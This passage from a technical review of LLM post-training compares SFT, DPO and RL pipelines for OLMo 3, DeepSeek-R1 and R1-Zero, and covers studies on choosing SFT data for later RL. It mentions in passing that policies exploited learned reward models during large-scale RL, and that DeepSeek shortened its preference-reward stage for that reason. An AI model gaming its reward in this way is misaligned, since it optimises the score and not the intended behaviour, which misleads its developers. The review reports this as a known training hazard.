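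After SFT, Ettinger and colleagues trained the Think model on more traces, this time from Qwen3 32B, and its performance fell. They then used Qwen3 32B's responses for DPO instead, always pairing them as the preferred response with a rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, so nobody rated the pairs. DPO on 200,000 prompts improved most of the scores below.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
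| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

In this 7B model, nearly all the improvement in programming came from DPO, and all the improvement in precise instruction following came from RL. Checkers supplied the RL rewards for mathematics, code and instruction following, and a language model judged general chat. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the RL stage had no KL penalty. The earlier stages could therefore affect RL only through the starting policy.

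### The instruct model and RL from the base

OLMo 3 Instruct answers without a reasoning trace, but its SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. It had therefore already learned from more than two million long demonstrations, which looking only at its final SFT set would miss. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that this final set has about 2.2 million examples. They omit reasoning traces, add function calls (structured requests to outside tools), and include responses from several OpenAI models. Preference training then encouraged shorter answers.

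To study how pretraining data affects RL, the institute also applied RL directly to the 7B base model, skipping SFT and DPO. These RL-Zero models cover mathematics, code, precise instruction following and a general mixture. Ettinger and colleagues removed RL prompts that overlapped with the base model's training data. On other base models, leaked benchmark questions can make even meaningless rewards appear to work.

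RL-Zero shows that RL can start without a separate SFT stage, but the model had already been trained on demonstrations. The last 100 billion tokens before its long-context training included instruction data and thinking traces to prepare it for post-training. The published data confirms this exposure, which was only a hypothesis for Qwen2.5. Comparing RL-Zero with Think also can't isolate the value of SFT, because Think went through DPO as well.

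### Choosing the proportions automatically

Both teams adjusted their mixtures by hand and judged them by scores after SFT. Two recent studies of mixture choice also measure performance immediately after SFT, so those studies can't show which mixture gives the best model after RL.

Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DYNAMIXSFT*, adjust the proportions during training. At regular intervals, their method takes one trial training step on a small batch from each dataset, records how much the loss falls, and undoes the step. Datasets with a larger recent fall then contribute more examples. If $p_k^{(0)}$ is the original share of dataset $k$ and $Q_k$ its running score, the new share is

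$$p_k = (1 - \gamma)\, \frac{p_k^{(0)} \exp(\lambda Q_k)}{\sum_j p_j^{(0)} \exp(\lambda Q_j)} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

Here $\lambda$ controls how strongly the scores change the mixture, $K$ is the number of datasets, and the last term keeps every dataset in the mixture. The fraction has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the original proportions in place of the reference policy.

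On the Tülu 3 mixture, the method raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's average on ten benchmarks from 31.4 to 33.1. On the older Tülu 2 mixture, an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 50.0 to 52.6. Equal shares for every dataset did worse than the original hand-chosen proportions, by almost five points for the 8B model on the Tülu 3 mixture. But the method favours data that the model is quickly learning to imitate, and InstructGPT's 16-epoch training showed that imitation loss and response quality can move in opposite directions.

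Yu, Li and colleagues examined a single category, code, in *How Code Helps Different Tasks?* (September 2026). They sorted 35,974 Python examples, all checked by running them, into ten groups by how the solution works, such as dynamic programming or text parsing. They then used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to fine-tune six models on each group and on a balanced mixture of all ten.

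The balanced mixture had only 1,706 examples, yet it raised average question-answering scores on all six models, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Its effect on coding scores was less reliable, with gains on three models and a loss of 6.5 points on Qwen3. The best group also depended on the model. General implementation tasks raised Llama 3.1's score on medium-difficulty MATH problems by 7.6 points, while dynamic programming lowered it by 2.9. The effects reversed on Llama 3.2, where general implementation tasks lowered the score by 1.9 points and dynamic programming raised it by 1.9.

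Yu and colleagues also found small mixtures of two or three groups that beat both their best single group and the full corpus, using about 10–15% of the data. Only 27 of 198 comparisons met the researchers' conditions, and they identified these after seeing the results on the same tests, so some may be due to chance. All six models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results apply more to adding code data to a finished assistant than to choosing an SFT mixture for a base model that will go on to RL.

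## DeepSeek-R1: starting from reasoning traces, and starting without them

Before OLMo 3's RL-Zero models, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran RL on a base model without SFT, on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero went straight to RL, while R1 first trained on thousands of long chain-of-thought traces, known as cold-start data. Checkers supplied most of the rewards for both, though R1's last stage also used reward models. The two models aren't a clean comparison of training with and without initial traces, because R1's cold-start traces began as R1-Zero's responses.

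### How R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's reward weighted accuracy and format equally. Checkers for final answers and code provided the accuracy reward, and the format reward required the model to put its reasoning inside designated tags. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit them during large-scale RL.

The prompt template described a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer each in their own pair of tags. DeepSeek kept the template this simple, with no worked examples, to avoid suggesting any particular way of solving problems.

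DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step, or about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. The KL coefficient β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek regularly replaced the reference policy with the current model, so the base model mattered mainly as the starting policy rather than as a constraint on later training.

On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has about a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Because 15.6% is an average, the base model may never have solved some of the harder problems, but the figure suggests that RL had many correct responses to reinforce from the start.

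The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Guo and colleagues counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", which became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and scores jumped, so some of the late change may come from the higher limit.

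Longer responses don't always indicate better reasoning. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO's standard loss divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer incurs a smaller penalty per token than a short one. They removed this division and the division by the group's standard deviation, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its responses grew less and its wrong answers became considerably shorter, with no loss of accuracy. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the growth in R1-Zero's responses had the same cause.

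### What R1-Zero did badly

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one trace, and its reasoning was hard to read. After the reasoning, it gave a final answer with no explanation. Neither part of the reward penalised any of this.

The model also became worse at some things the reward didn't cover. On IFEval, which tests precise instruction following, DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 58.6 and R1-Zero scored 46.6. On Aider, which tests code editing, R1-Zero scored 12.2, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 49.6. An SFT stage would normally teach the habits these tests require.

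### Collecting the cold-start traces

DeepSeek added the cold start mainly to make a better product. Guo and colleagues say users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like one person's thoughts, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns.

DeepSeek made the traces by gathering thousands of reasoning prompts and sampling several responses to each from R1-Zero. It kept the responses that reached the correct answer in a readable format, and filtered out those that were repetitive or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, and a language model used these as examples for rewriting more of them. DeepSeek-V3 also translated the reasoning into the language of the question and wrote a short solution to replace R1-Zero's bare answer. People then checked the results.

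In a finished record, the prompt is the problem. The response starts with first-person reasoning that restates the problem, works through it and checks the steps, and ends with a concise, formatted solution. DeepSeek also generated short traces for easy sums such as 1 + 2, so that the model would not answer them at length.

The cold start did not permanently fix the mixing of languages. DeepSeek ran RL on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had trained on the same cold-start data, and its traces drifted into mixed languages as training went on. Adding a reward for the proportion of words in the target language kept the traces consistent but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek used this reward for R1 as well. Without it, RL weakened the consistency that the demonstrations had taught, much as Tülu 3's later training stages weakened its resistance to jailbreaks.

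### The 800,000 later samples

After R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to build a much larger SFT set. The team applied rejection sampling to the reasoning prompts, keeping only correct responses. Where no rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples.

About 200,000 more examples covered tasks such as writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering, and some of them came from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reasoning trace before the answer, but simple messages such as "hello" got a reply with no trace.

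| Category | Samples | Share of samples | Mean length (tokens) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49.1% | 6,094 | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26.2% | 7,436 | 36.4% |
| General | 177,812 | 22.1% | 1,420 | 5.9% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 2,739 | 0.7% |
| Science | 10,124 | 1.3% | 4,929 | 1.2% |

General tasks make up more than a fifth of the samples but only about 6% of the tokens. Nearly all the samples are single-turn, which Guo and colleagues say may limit R1 in longer conversations.

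DeepSeek then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on this set instead of continuing from the RL-trained model. The first RL stage therefore influenced the final R1 only through the responses it contributed to the SFT data.

A second RL stage followed, aimed at matching human preferences. It used checkers for reasoning prompts and reward models for helpfulness and safety on general prompts. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, judged the 66,000 comparisons used to train the helpfulness model. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

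### Scores at each stage

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after cold-start SFT | R1 after first RL | R1 after second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
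| Aider | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

In mathematics and science, the cold start didn't lead to a better result than starting without SFT. After its first RL stage, R1 still scored below R1-Zero on AIME, CNMO and GPQA. The final R1 is slightly ahead on AIME, which has only 30 problems, but about nine points behind on CNMO and four behind on GPQA. Guo and colleagues suggest that human ideas of good reasoning may limit the potential of R1-Zero's raw reasoning.

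The cold start improved instruction following much more than the first RL stage did. Before any RL, R1 already scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IFEval. The first RL stage added only 0.3 points on IFEval, but it added 15 on AIME. R1 also scored higher than R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench from the cold start onwards.

The two RL runs differed in more than their starting policies. R1-Zero could write longer responses late in training, and R1 also had the language reward. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 GPU hours, against 41,000 for R1. The cold start might have reduced the RL compute R1 needed, but the traces came from R1-Zero, so making R1 also required the compute used to train R1-Zero.

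After the second SFT stage, the base model fine-tuned on the 800,000 samples scored 78.1 on AIME, higher than the RL model that had supplied the reasoning traces. SFT can therefore recover the benefits of an earlier RL run by training on its filtered responses, so the term "SFT model" poorly describes how much RL a starting policy has inherited.

### Distilling traces or running RL directly

Distillation trains one model on another's responses. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 samples and released them without further RL. To test an alternative to distillation, it ran RL directly on the Qwen2.5-32B base model for more than 10,000 steps, using mathematics, code and science problems.

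| Test | RL on Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on the 800,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The smaller model did better on every test when fine-tuned on the traces than when trained with RL, probably because RL could reinforce only the solutions it sampled, while the traces included ones it would rarely have found itself. The gap is largest on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and small on MATH, where both models already solve nearly every problem.

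RL on a model about 20 times larger had produced most of the traces, so this experiment compares training a weaker model on the results of that RL with running RL on the weaker model itself. It doesn't show that SFT beats RL in general. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is economical but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL. They also expect RL after distillation to bring substantial further gains, but they left that combination to other researchers. The experiment therefore shows that traces can produce a strong SFT model, but it doesn't establish whether that model is the best place to start RL.

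### What in a trace helps RL

Reasoning traces could help RL by supplying correct solutions, a longer response format or useful problem-solving behaviours. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, separated these explanations using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, players given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

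They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same PPO settings. A checker gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. The models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

To explain the difference, the researchers counted four behaviours in the models' responses:

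- **Verification**, or checking a result against what the problem requires.
- **Backtracking**, or abandoning an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting**, or breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining**, or reasoning from the target to the starting numbers.

Before any RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama, a difference that was not visible in their starting scores. Qwen's improvement during RL coincided with more verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

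Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on 1,000 traces before RL, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces, instructed to use particular behaviours. Priming with traces that included backtracking let Llama match or exceed the original Qwen after RL. A set with the same behaviours but only wrong answers worked as well as one that included correct answers.

Two control sets contained no reasoning: one had empty traces, and the other had placeholder tokens matching the length of the real ones. Llama trained on either set before RL reached only about 30–35% after it, so neither the layout nor the extra length explains the gain. Training on empty traces also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful behaviours.

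The wrong sums in Misra and colleagues' experiment seem to have helped by teaching a format, while on Countdown, ways of searching for an answer also helped. In both experiments, RL could correct the errors because a checker scored every response. A reward model might give a high score to a confident trace with a wrong answer, so these results don't show that wrong demonstrations are harmless before RLHF.

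When the priming traces contained all four behaviours, RL strengthened verification and backtracking and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. But the latter two survived when the traces paired each with backtracking alone. RL kept the behaviours from the SFT data that helped with the game.

The researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four behaviours, and after RL it performed about as well as Qwen. Similar text with few of the behaviours brought little improvement. The gain from RL therefore depends on whether the starting policy shows the behaviours, which it can learn in either pretraining or SFT. All this evidence comes from small models on one game, and writing or conversation may reward different behaviours.

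Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested the effect of variety in the traces more directly. They invented arithmetic puzzles with relabelled numbers so that a model could not rely on familiar sums. In some puzzles, the model had to find the result of a series of steps, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest by working backwards.

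The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions, backward solutions, or a mixture. All three versions solved about 80% of short puzzles. After RL on longer puzzles with a checker, the mixed version solved at least 95%, the forward version about 60% and the backward version about 50%. Before RL, the mixed version chose its method at random, and RL taught it which method suited which puzzle. The researchers saw no new method emerge during RL.

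Traces therefore help when they make useful behaviours common enough for RL to sample, and a starting policy that uses several methods gives RL more approaches to select from than one that has mastered a single method. However, Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's answers to mathematics problems were not necessarily more accurate when they included self-reflection.

### Does R1-Zero make SFT unnecessary?

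R1-Zero seriously challenges the view that RL needs SFT first. Guo and colleagues argue that SFT can hold a model back, because solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that the model would otherwise learn through RL. R1's cold start doesn't test this claim, since its traces came from R1-Zero and included both reflection and checking.

The main reply is that the base model had already seen something like SFT data. Guo and colleagues say that they added no synthetic data to DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data, but that some web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The large amount of mathematics and code also exposed the model to many reasoning traces. They accept that this exposure helped it produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

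Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" when answering mathematics problems in the R1-Zero template. DeepSeek found that "wait" was rare early in training, which is consistent with this result because RL needs only occasional examples of a behaviour to make it common.

To try to rule out exposure to traces from reasoning models, DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. After RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. The release date rules out traces from o1, but the model could still have seen worked solutions from textbooks, websites or earlier chat models.

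Results on other base models also suggest that RL without SFT depends heavily on pretraining. Liu and colleagues found that RL barely improved Llama-3.2-3B at mathematics until they continued its pretraining on mathematical text. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful gains on AIME, because the models became repetitive as their responses grew longer. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of RL on a range of base models, reports that training fails if the problems are too difficult for the base model to explore.

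Some apparent gains from RL may also come from recovering ability the model already had. Liu and colleagues ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two different chat templates and with no template. The starting scores differed greatly, but with suitable training questions all three versions ended at around 40%. An unsuitable template had suppressed the model's existing ability, and much of the improvement from RL consisted of restoring it.

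R1-Zero therefore shows that a separate SFT stage is unnecessary when a checker supplies the reward and the base model already samples some correct, well-reasoned responses. It doesn't show that RL can work without any demonstrations, because pretraining may have supplied some. It also provides little evidence about RLHF, since R1-Zero never trained on preferences and did poorly on open-ended requests. Guo and colleagues call both SFT and RL indispensable to R1, with SFT most useful for tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define.

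SFT is still a normal part of the pipeline in the 2026 literature. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe recent systems as combining SFT, preference training, RL and distillation in several stages. They argue that SFT can bring useful behaviours within reliable reach of a model that would seldom produce them, and that RL usually improves behaviour already within reach.

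Developers may keep a cold start even with a capable model. In a smaller project, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic reasoning traces before GRPO to teach it the response format and stabilise its output. During GRPO, a language model graded answers against medical criteria to produce the rewards. Accuracy rose from 36.2% for the original model to 50.2% after both stages, a gain that combines the effects of SFT and RL.

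A survey and a medical project are too little evidence to tell whether the developers of the leading open-weight models still use a separate cold start. Whether they do may also matter less as developers add instruction data and reasoning traces to the last part of pretraining, which the Allen Institute did for OLMo 3.

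## SFT-then-RL experiments: when a higher SFT score does not help

Five papers published in 2025 and 2026 tested whether a better SFT model helps by running the same RL from several SFT models and comparing the results. The experiments below used rewards from checkers, mostly on mathematics problems, so they test RLVR, not RLHF. In the earliest paper, the stronger SFT models stayed ahead after RL. The other four found cases where they didn't. Whether a model keeps its lead seems to depend on how it got its higher SFT score.

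### AceReason-Nemotron 1.1: the stronger model stays ahead

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of increasing size. They collected 247,000 mathematics prompts and 136,000 coding prompts and generated responses with DeepSeek-R1. They removed some of the easier prompts, using short responses as a sign that a problem was easy.

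The smallest dataset, v1, had 36,000 examples and the largest, v7, had 2.2 million. Up to v4, the researchers only added new prompts, each with a single response. From v5, they also added more responses per prompt. Going from v6 to v7 nearly doubled the responses per prompt, kept the number of prompts about the same, and raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 8 points. A regression across the seven datasets suggested that new prompts helped more than extra responses. This ranking is tentative because the regression fitted three coefficients to only seven points, and four of the datasets had one response per prompt.

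The researchers then ran the same mathematics-only RL from the v5 model, the v7 model, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, so each SFT model served only as a starting policy. RL removed most of v7's lead over v5. The lead fell from 6.6 points to 1.6 on AIME 2024, and from 5.5 points to 1.6 on coding problems, which this RL didn't include.

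On AIME 2025, v5 again closed most of its gap with v7 during RL, but DeepSeek's distilled model stayed well behind. Liu, Yang and colleagues conclude that RL can't make up for a large difference in SFT quality. But they also say that v5 and the distilled model were about equally good at mathematics before RL, so their starting scores don't easily explain why only v5 came close to v7.

The finished models' results are similarly mixed. AceReason-Nemotron 1.0 started from DeepSeek's distilled model and version 1.1 from v7, and both went through the same RL recipe, first on mathematics and then on code.

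| Test | 1.0 before and after RL | 1.1 before and after RL | Lead of 1.1 before RL | Lead of 1.1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.5 → 69.0 | 62.0 → 72.6 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.0 → 53.6 | 48.4 → 64.8 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6 → 51.8 | 48.8 → 57.2 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.1 → 44.1 | 43.8 → 52.1 | 9.7 | 8.0 |

The lead shrank on three tests and grew on AIME 2025, which is newer than AIME 2024 and less likely to have leaked into the training data.

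Liu, Yang and colleagues say their conclusion holds only if the RL itself is effective, which depends partly on the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the rollouts are. After the second RL stage, a temperature of 0.85 gave 56.8% on AIME 2025, while 0.6 gave 52.4%. As a rule of thumb, they suggest choosing a temperature that keeps entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, near 0.3. A model with low entropy after SFT may therefore need a higher temperature, and a comparison that uses one temperature for every model could put some of them at a disadvantage.

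Their RL also gave a small example of a lower-scoring model being a better starting point. The first stage limited responses to 8,000 tokens and cut the AIME 2025 score from 48.4% to 44.6%. The next stage then reached 56.7%, but only 51.8% when the researchers skipped the first. They think the short limit taught the model to reason more concisely than the DeepSeek-R1 traces it had imitated.

### What the SFT score leaves out

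Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested the same assumption with many more SFT models, training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters over more than a million GPU hours. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, and fine-tuned each on different amounts and selections of mathematical reasoning traces. The traces for Mistral and Qwen3 came from the AceReason team's released dataset. They then applied GRPO with β set to zero. The scores are average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

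The Llama and Mistral models had already been through instruction tuning, so SFT here means a further round on reasoning traces.

In one set of Llama 3 8B runs, models with higher SFT scores tended to have higher final scores, but the SFT score explained only 43% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.66). Kang and colleagues identified two ways of raising the SFT score that didn't improve the final score.

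Repeating examples many times was one way to raise the SFT score without raising the score after RL. Training Mistral for eight epochs on the same examples took four times the compute of two epochs and gave a higher SFT score, but a lower score after RL. In a comparison on Llama, a model trained on varied, unrepeated examples was 5% behind on MATH-500 after SFT and 5.94% ahead after RL. Some repetition still helped. In most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

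This doesn't directly contradict AceReason, which used five or six epochs of SFT because SFT scores stopped improving at that point. The paper reports no RL runs started from earlier epochs.

Training on easy examples, chosen by taking the shortest traces, raised SFT scores faster than training on a random selection but left the models significantly worse after RL. One short trace answers a question about an 18-metre train that passes a pole in 9 seconds and then has to cross a 36-metre bridge. The solution takes a few lines of arithmetic, and the trace is about 700 tokens long, while the longest traces run to about 8,000. Kang and colleagues say that the short traces are close to what the model already writes, which makes them easy to learn but poor preparation for harder problems. They point out that several popular methods for selecting SFT data favour such examples.

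The three models also responded differently. As Mistral trained on more randomly chosen examples, its scores after SFT and after RL both rose. Qwen3's SFT score also rose substantially, but its score after RL did not change. Training Qwen3 for more SFT epochs left it with a lower score after RL than the base model reached without SFT. Only two data selections clearly improved Qwen3's score after RL: the longest traces, and a mixture of 10,000 of the longest with 10,000 of the shortest. The mixture gave the best Qwen3 result in the study.

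Kang and colleagues don't explain why Qwen3 differs. Its pretraining may have already taught it most of what an ordinary trace contains, as Liu, Chen and colleagues suspected of Qwen2.5. SFT would then change how reliably Qwen3 answers on the first attempt without adding much for RL to use, and only unusually long traces would teach it anything new.

These results may depend on the sampling temperature, which was 1.0 in all the RL runs. If repetition lowers the entropy of a model's outputs, the AceReason rule would give a higher temperature, which might recover some of the lost potential. The study doesn't test this. Even if a higher temperature helped, a developer who picks a checkpoint by its SFT score and then runs a standard RL recipe would still pick the wrong one.

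### Two better predictors

A single RL run in this study took up to five days, so developers would like to know in advance which SFT model to use. A short trial of RL isn't a reliable guide, because the model that improves fastest at first may not end with the highest score. Kang and colleagues propose two measurements that need no RL.

The first is the SFT loss on held-out reasoning examples. As a model trains repeatedly on the same data, its benchmark score can keep rising after this loss starts to rise, and the models with higher loss gained less from RL. The InstructGPT researchers had seen the same divergence, and they chose their starting model for RL partly for its low held-out loss. A rising loss can mean that the model now gives little probability to good solutions other than its most likely one, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

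The second measurement is pass@k at a large $k$, such as 64, because much of what GRPO does is turn occasional successes into regular ones. The researchers sampled $n = 256$ responses to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and estimated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses drawn from the 256 are all wrong. Suppose a model gets 4 of its 256 responses to a problem right. Its pass@1 is 1.6%, which hardly affects an average score, but its pass@64 is about 69%. Problems that the model can solve but rarely does therefore add much more to pass@64 than to pass@1.

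To compare the predictors, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results of some SFT models and used it to predict the final scores of the others. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in final scores that the predictions explained.

| What varied between the SFT models | Model | SFT score | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
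| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Both predictors also ranked the models better than the SFT score did, with rank correlations with the final score of between 0.90 and 0.98, compared with between 0.69 and 0.78 for the SFT score. Held-out loss has no entries in the last two rows because it isn't comparable between models trained on different selections. A model trained on short traces will have a higher loss on long ones simply because they are unlike its training data.

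This table is based on less evidence than the size of the study suggests. Each row uses only 10 to 17 SFT models, and the Mistral figures in the second row varied widely depending on which models were used for the fit. The table also omits Qwen3, the model whose SFT score was most misleading. Its final scores hardly differed between SFT recipes, so Kang and colleagues treated it as a qualitative example and didn't test the predictors on it. The results cover only mathematics and GRPO.

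### Drift from the base model

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, also found that the checkpoint with the best SFT score often isn't the best one to start RL from. They attribute this to what they call distributional forgetting, in which the model moves too far from the base model's distribution. According to their analysis, this happens before conventional overfitting. If so, a developer who waits for the held-out loss to rise may stop SFT too late.

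The first remedy is to stop SFT when the model's responses are most varied, as measured by entropy and by self-BLEU, which scores how much the responses overlap in wording. On mathematics benchmarks, the checkpoints with the most varied responses consistently gave better results after RL than the checkpoints with the best SFT scores.

The second remedy is a new loss, Adaptive Early-Stop Loss (AESL), which in effect stops SFT early on the parts of a response that the model has learned and continues it on the rest. The blog Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing describes two adjustments in its post *Why the Best SFT Checkpoint May Hurt RL Performance*, which summarises the paper. AESL reduces the weight of a token once the model gives it a high probability. It also relaxes the loss on later tokens when the model is confident about the text leading up to them. Li and colleagues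 report that RL performs better when it starts from AESL models than from models trained with standard SFT or existing cold-start methods.

Drift from the base model can't be the whole explanation. In the study by Kang and colleagues, the shortest traces were the closest to the model's own writing, so they should have caused less drift, but they prepared the model badly for RL. An SFT model could also stay close to the base model by learning very little. Diversity has to be of a useful kind, since a model can also be diverse by making many different mistakes.

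### Demonstrations that the model would not continue

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the data fixed and changed the SFT loss. Several recent losses weight some tokens more than others to raise SFT scores. The researchers trained models with a range of these losses, then gave them all the same RL on synthetic logic puzzles. A program generates and checks the puzzles, so the test problems can't have leaked into pretraining.

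The advantage of the stronger checkpoints often shrank after RL and sometimes reversed. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the best SFT score came from a loss called TopLogP, which trains only on tokens whose probability under the model is already at or above a threshold. After RL, that model was the worst of all, below the one trained with the ordinary SFT loss. Pass@k at large $k$ did not always predict the ranking after RL either. It may be a good predictor when only the data or the number of epochs changes, and a weaker one when the loss changes too.

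Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversals to a mismatch: SFT trains the model on another model's text, while RL trains it on text it generates itself. A demonstration may begin with a step that helps only because of the steps that follow. If the model being trained would hardly ever take those later steps, learning the first one leads it into a line of reasoning it can't finish.

Their remedy, PEAR, gives such tokens less weight. In its token-level version, the weight on the token at position $t$ is

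$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the model that wrote the demonstration, $T$ is the length of the response, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. The product runs over the tokens after position $t$, so it measures how likely the model in training is to continue as the demonstration does, relative to the model that wrote it. Suppose two tokens remain, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 under the model that wrote them and 0.1 and 0.2 under the model in training. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight is 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03, so the token at position $t$ has almost no effect on training.

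Products of thousands of ratios are unstable, so the method limits how large or small the ratios and weights can get. Another version computes weights for blocks of tokens, and a third computes one weight for the whole response.

Across models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, PEAR consistently led to better results after RL than ordinary SFT on the same data. Among the largest gains, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 38.3% on the logic puzzles after RL, compared with 13.1% with ordinary SFT. On AIME 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a pass@8 of 35% instead of 5%, although the test has 30 problems, so this means nine more solved. PEAR models also changed their weights less during RL, which fits the idea that SFT had left them closer to where RL would take them.

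The method needs the token probabilities from the model that generated the demonstrations. These are easy to obtain for an open model and usually unavailable for a commercial one, though the researchers report that a substitute model also works. Demonstrations written by people have no such probabilities.

### PriFT: weights from the model before SFT

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, examined why some reweighted losses raise the SFT score but leave little for RL to improve. Their main example is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, to avoid forcing the model to learn tokens that fit badly with what it knows. But the weights change during training. A token that starts out likely gets a large weight, which makes it likelier and raises its weight again. On held-out examples, DFT pushed the probabilities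 of the tokens that the model initially favoured towards one and those of the least favoured towards zero.

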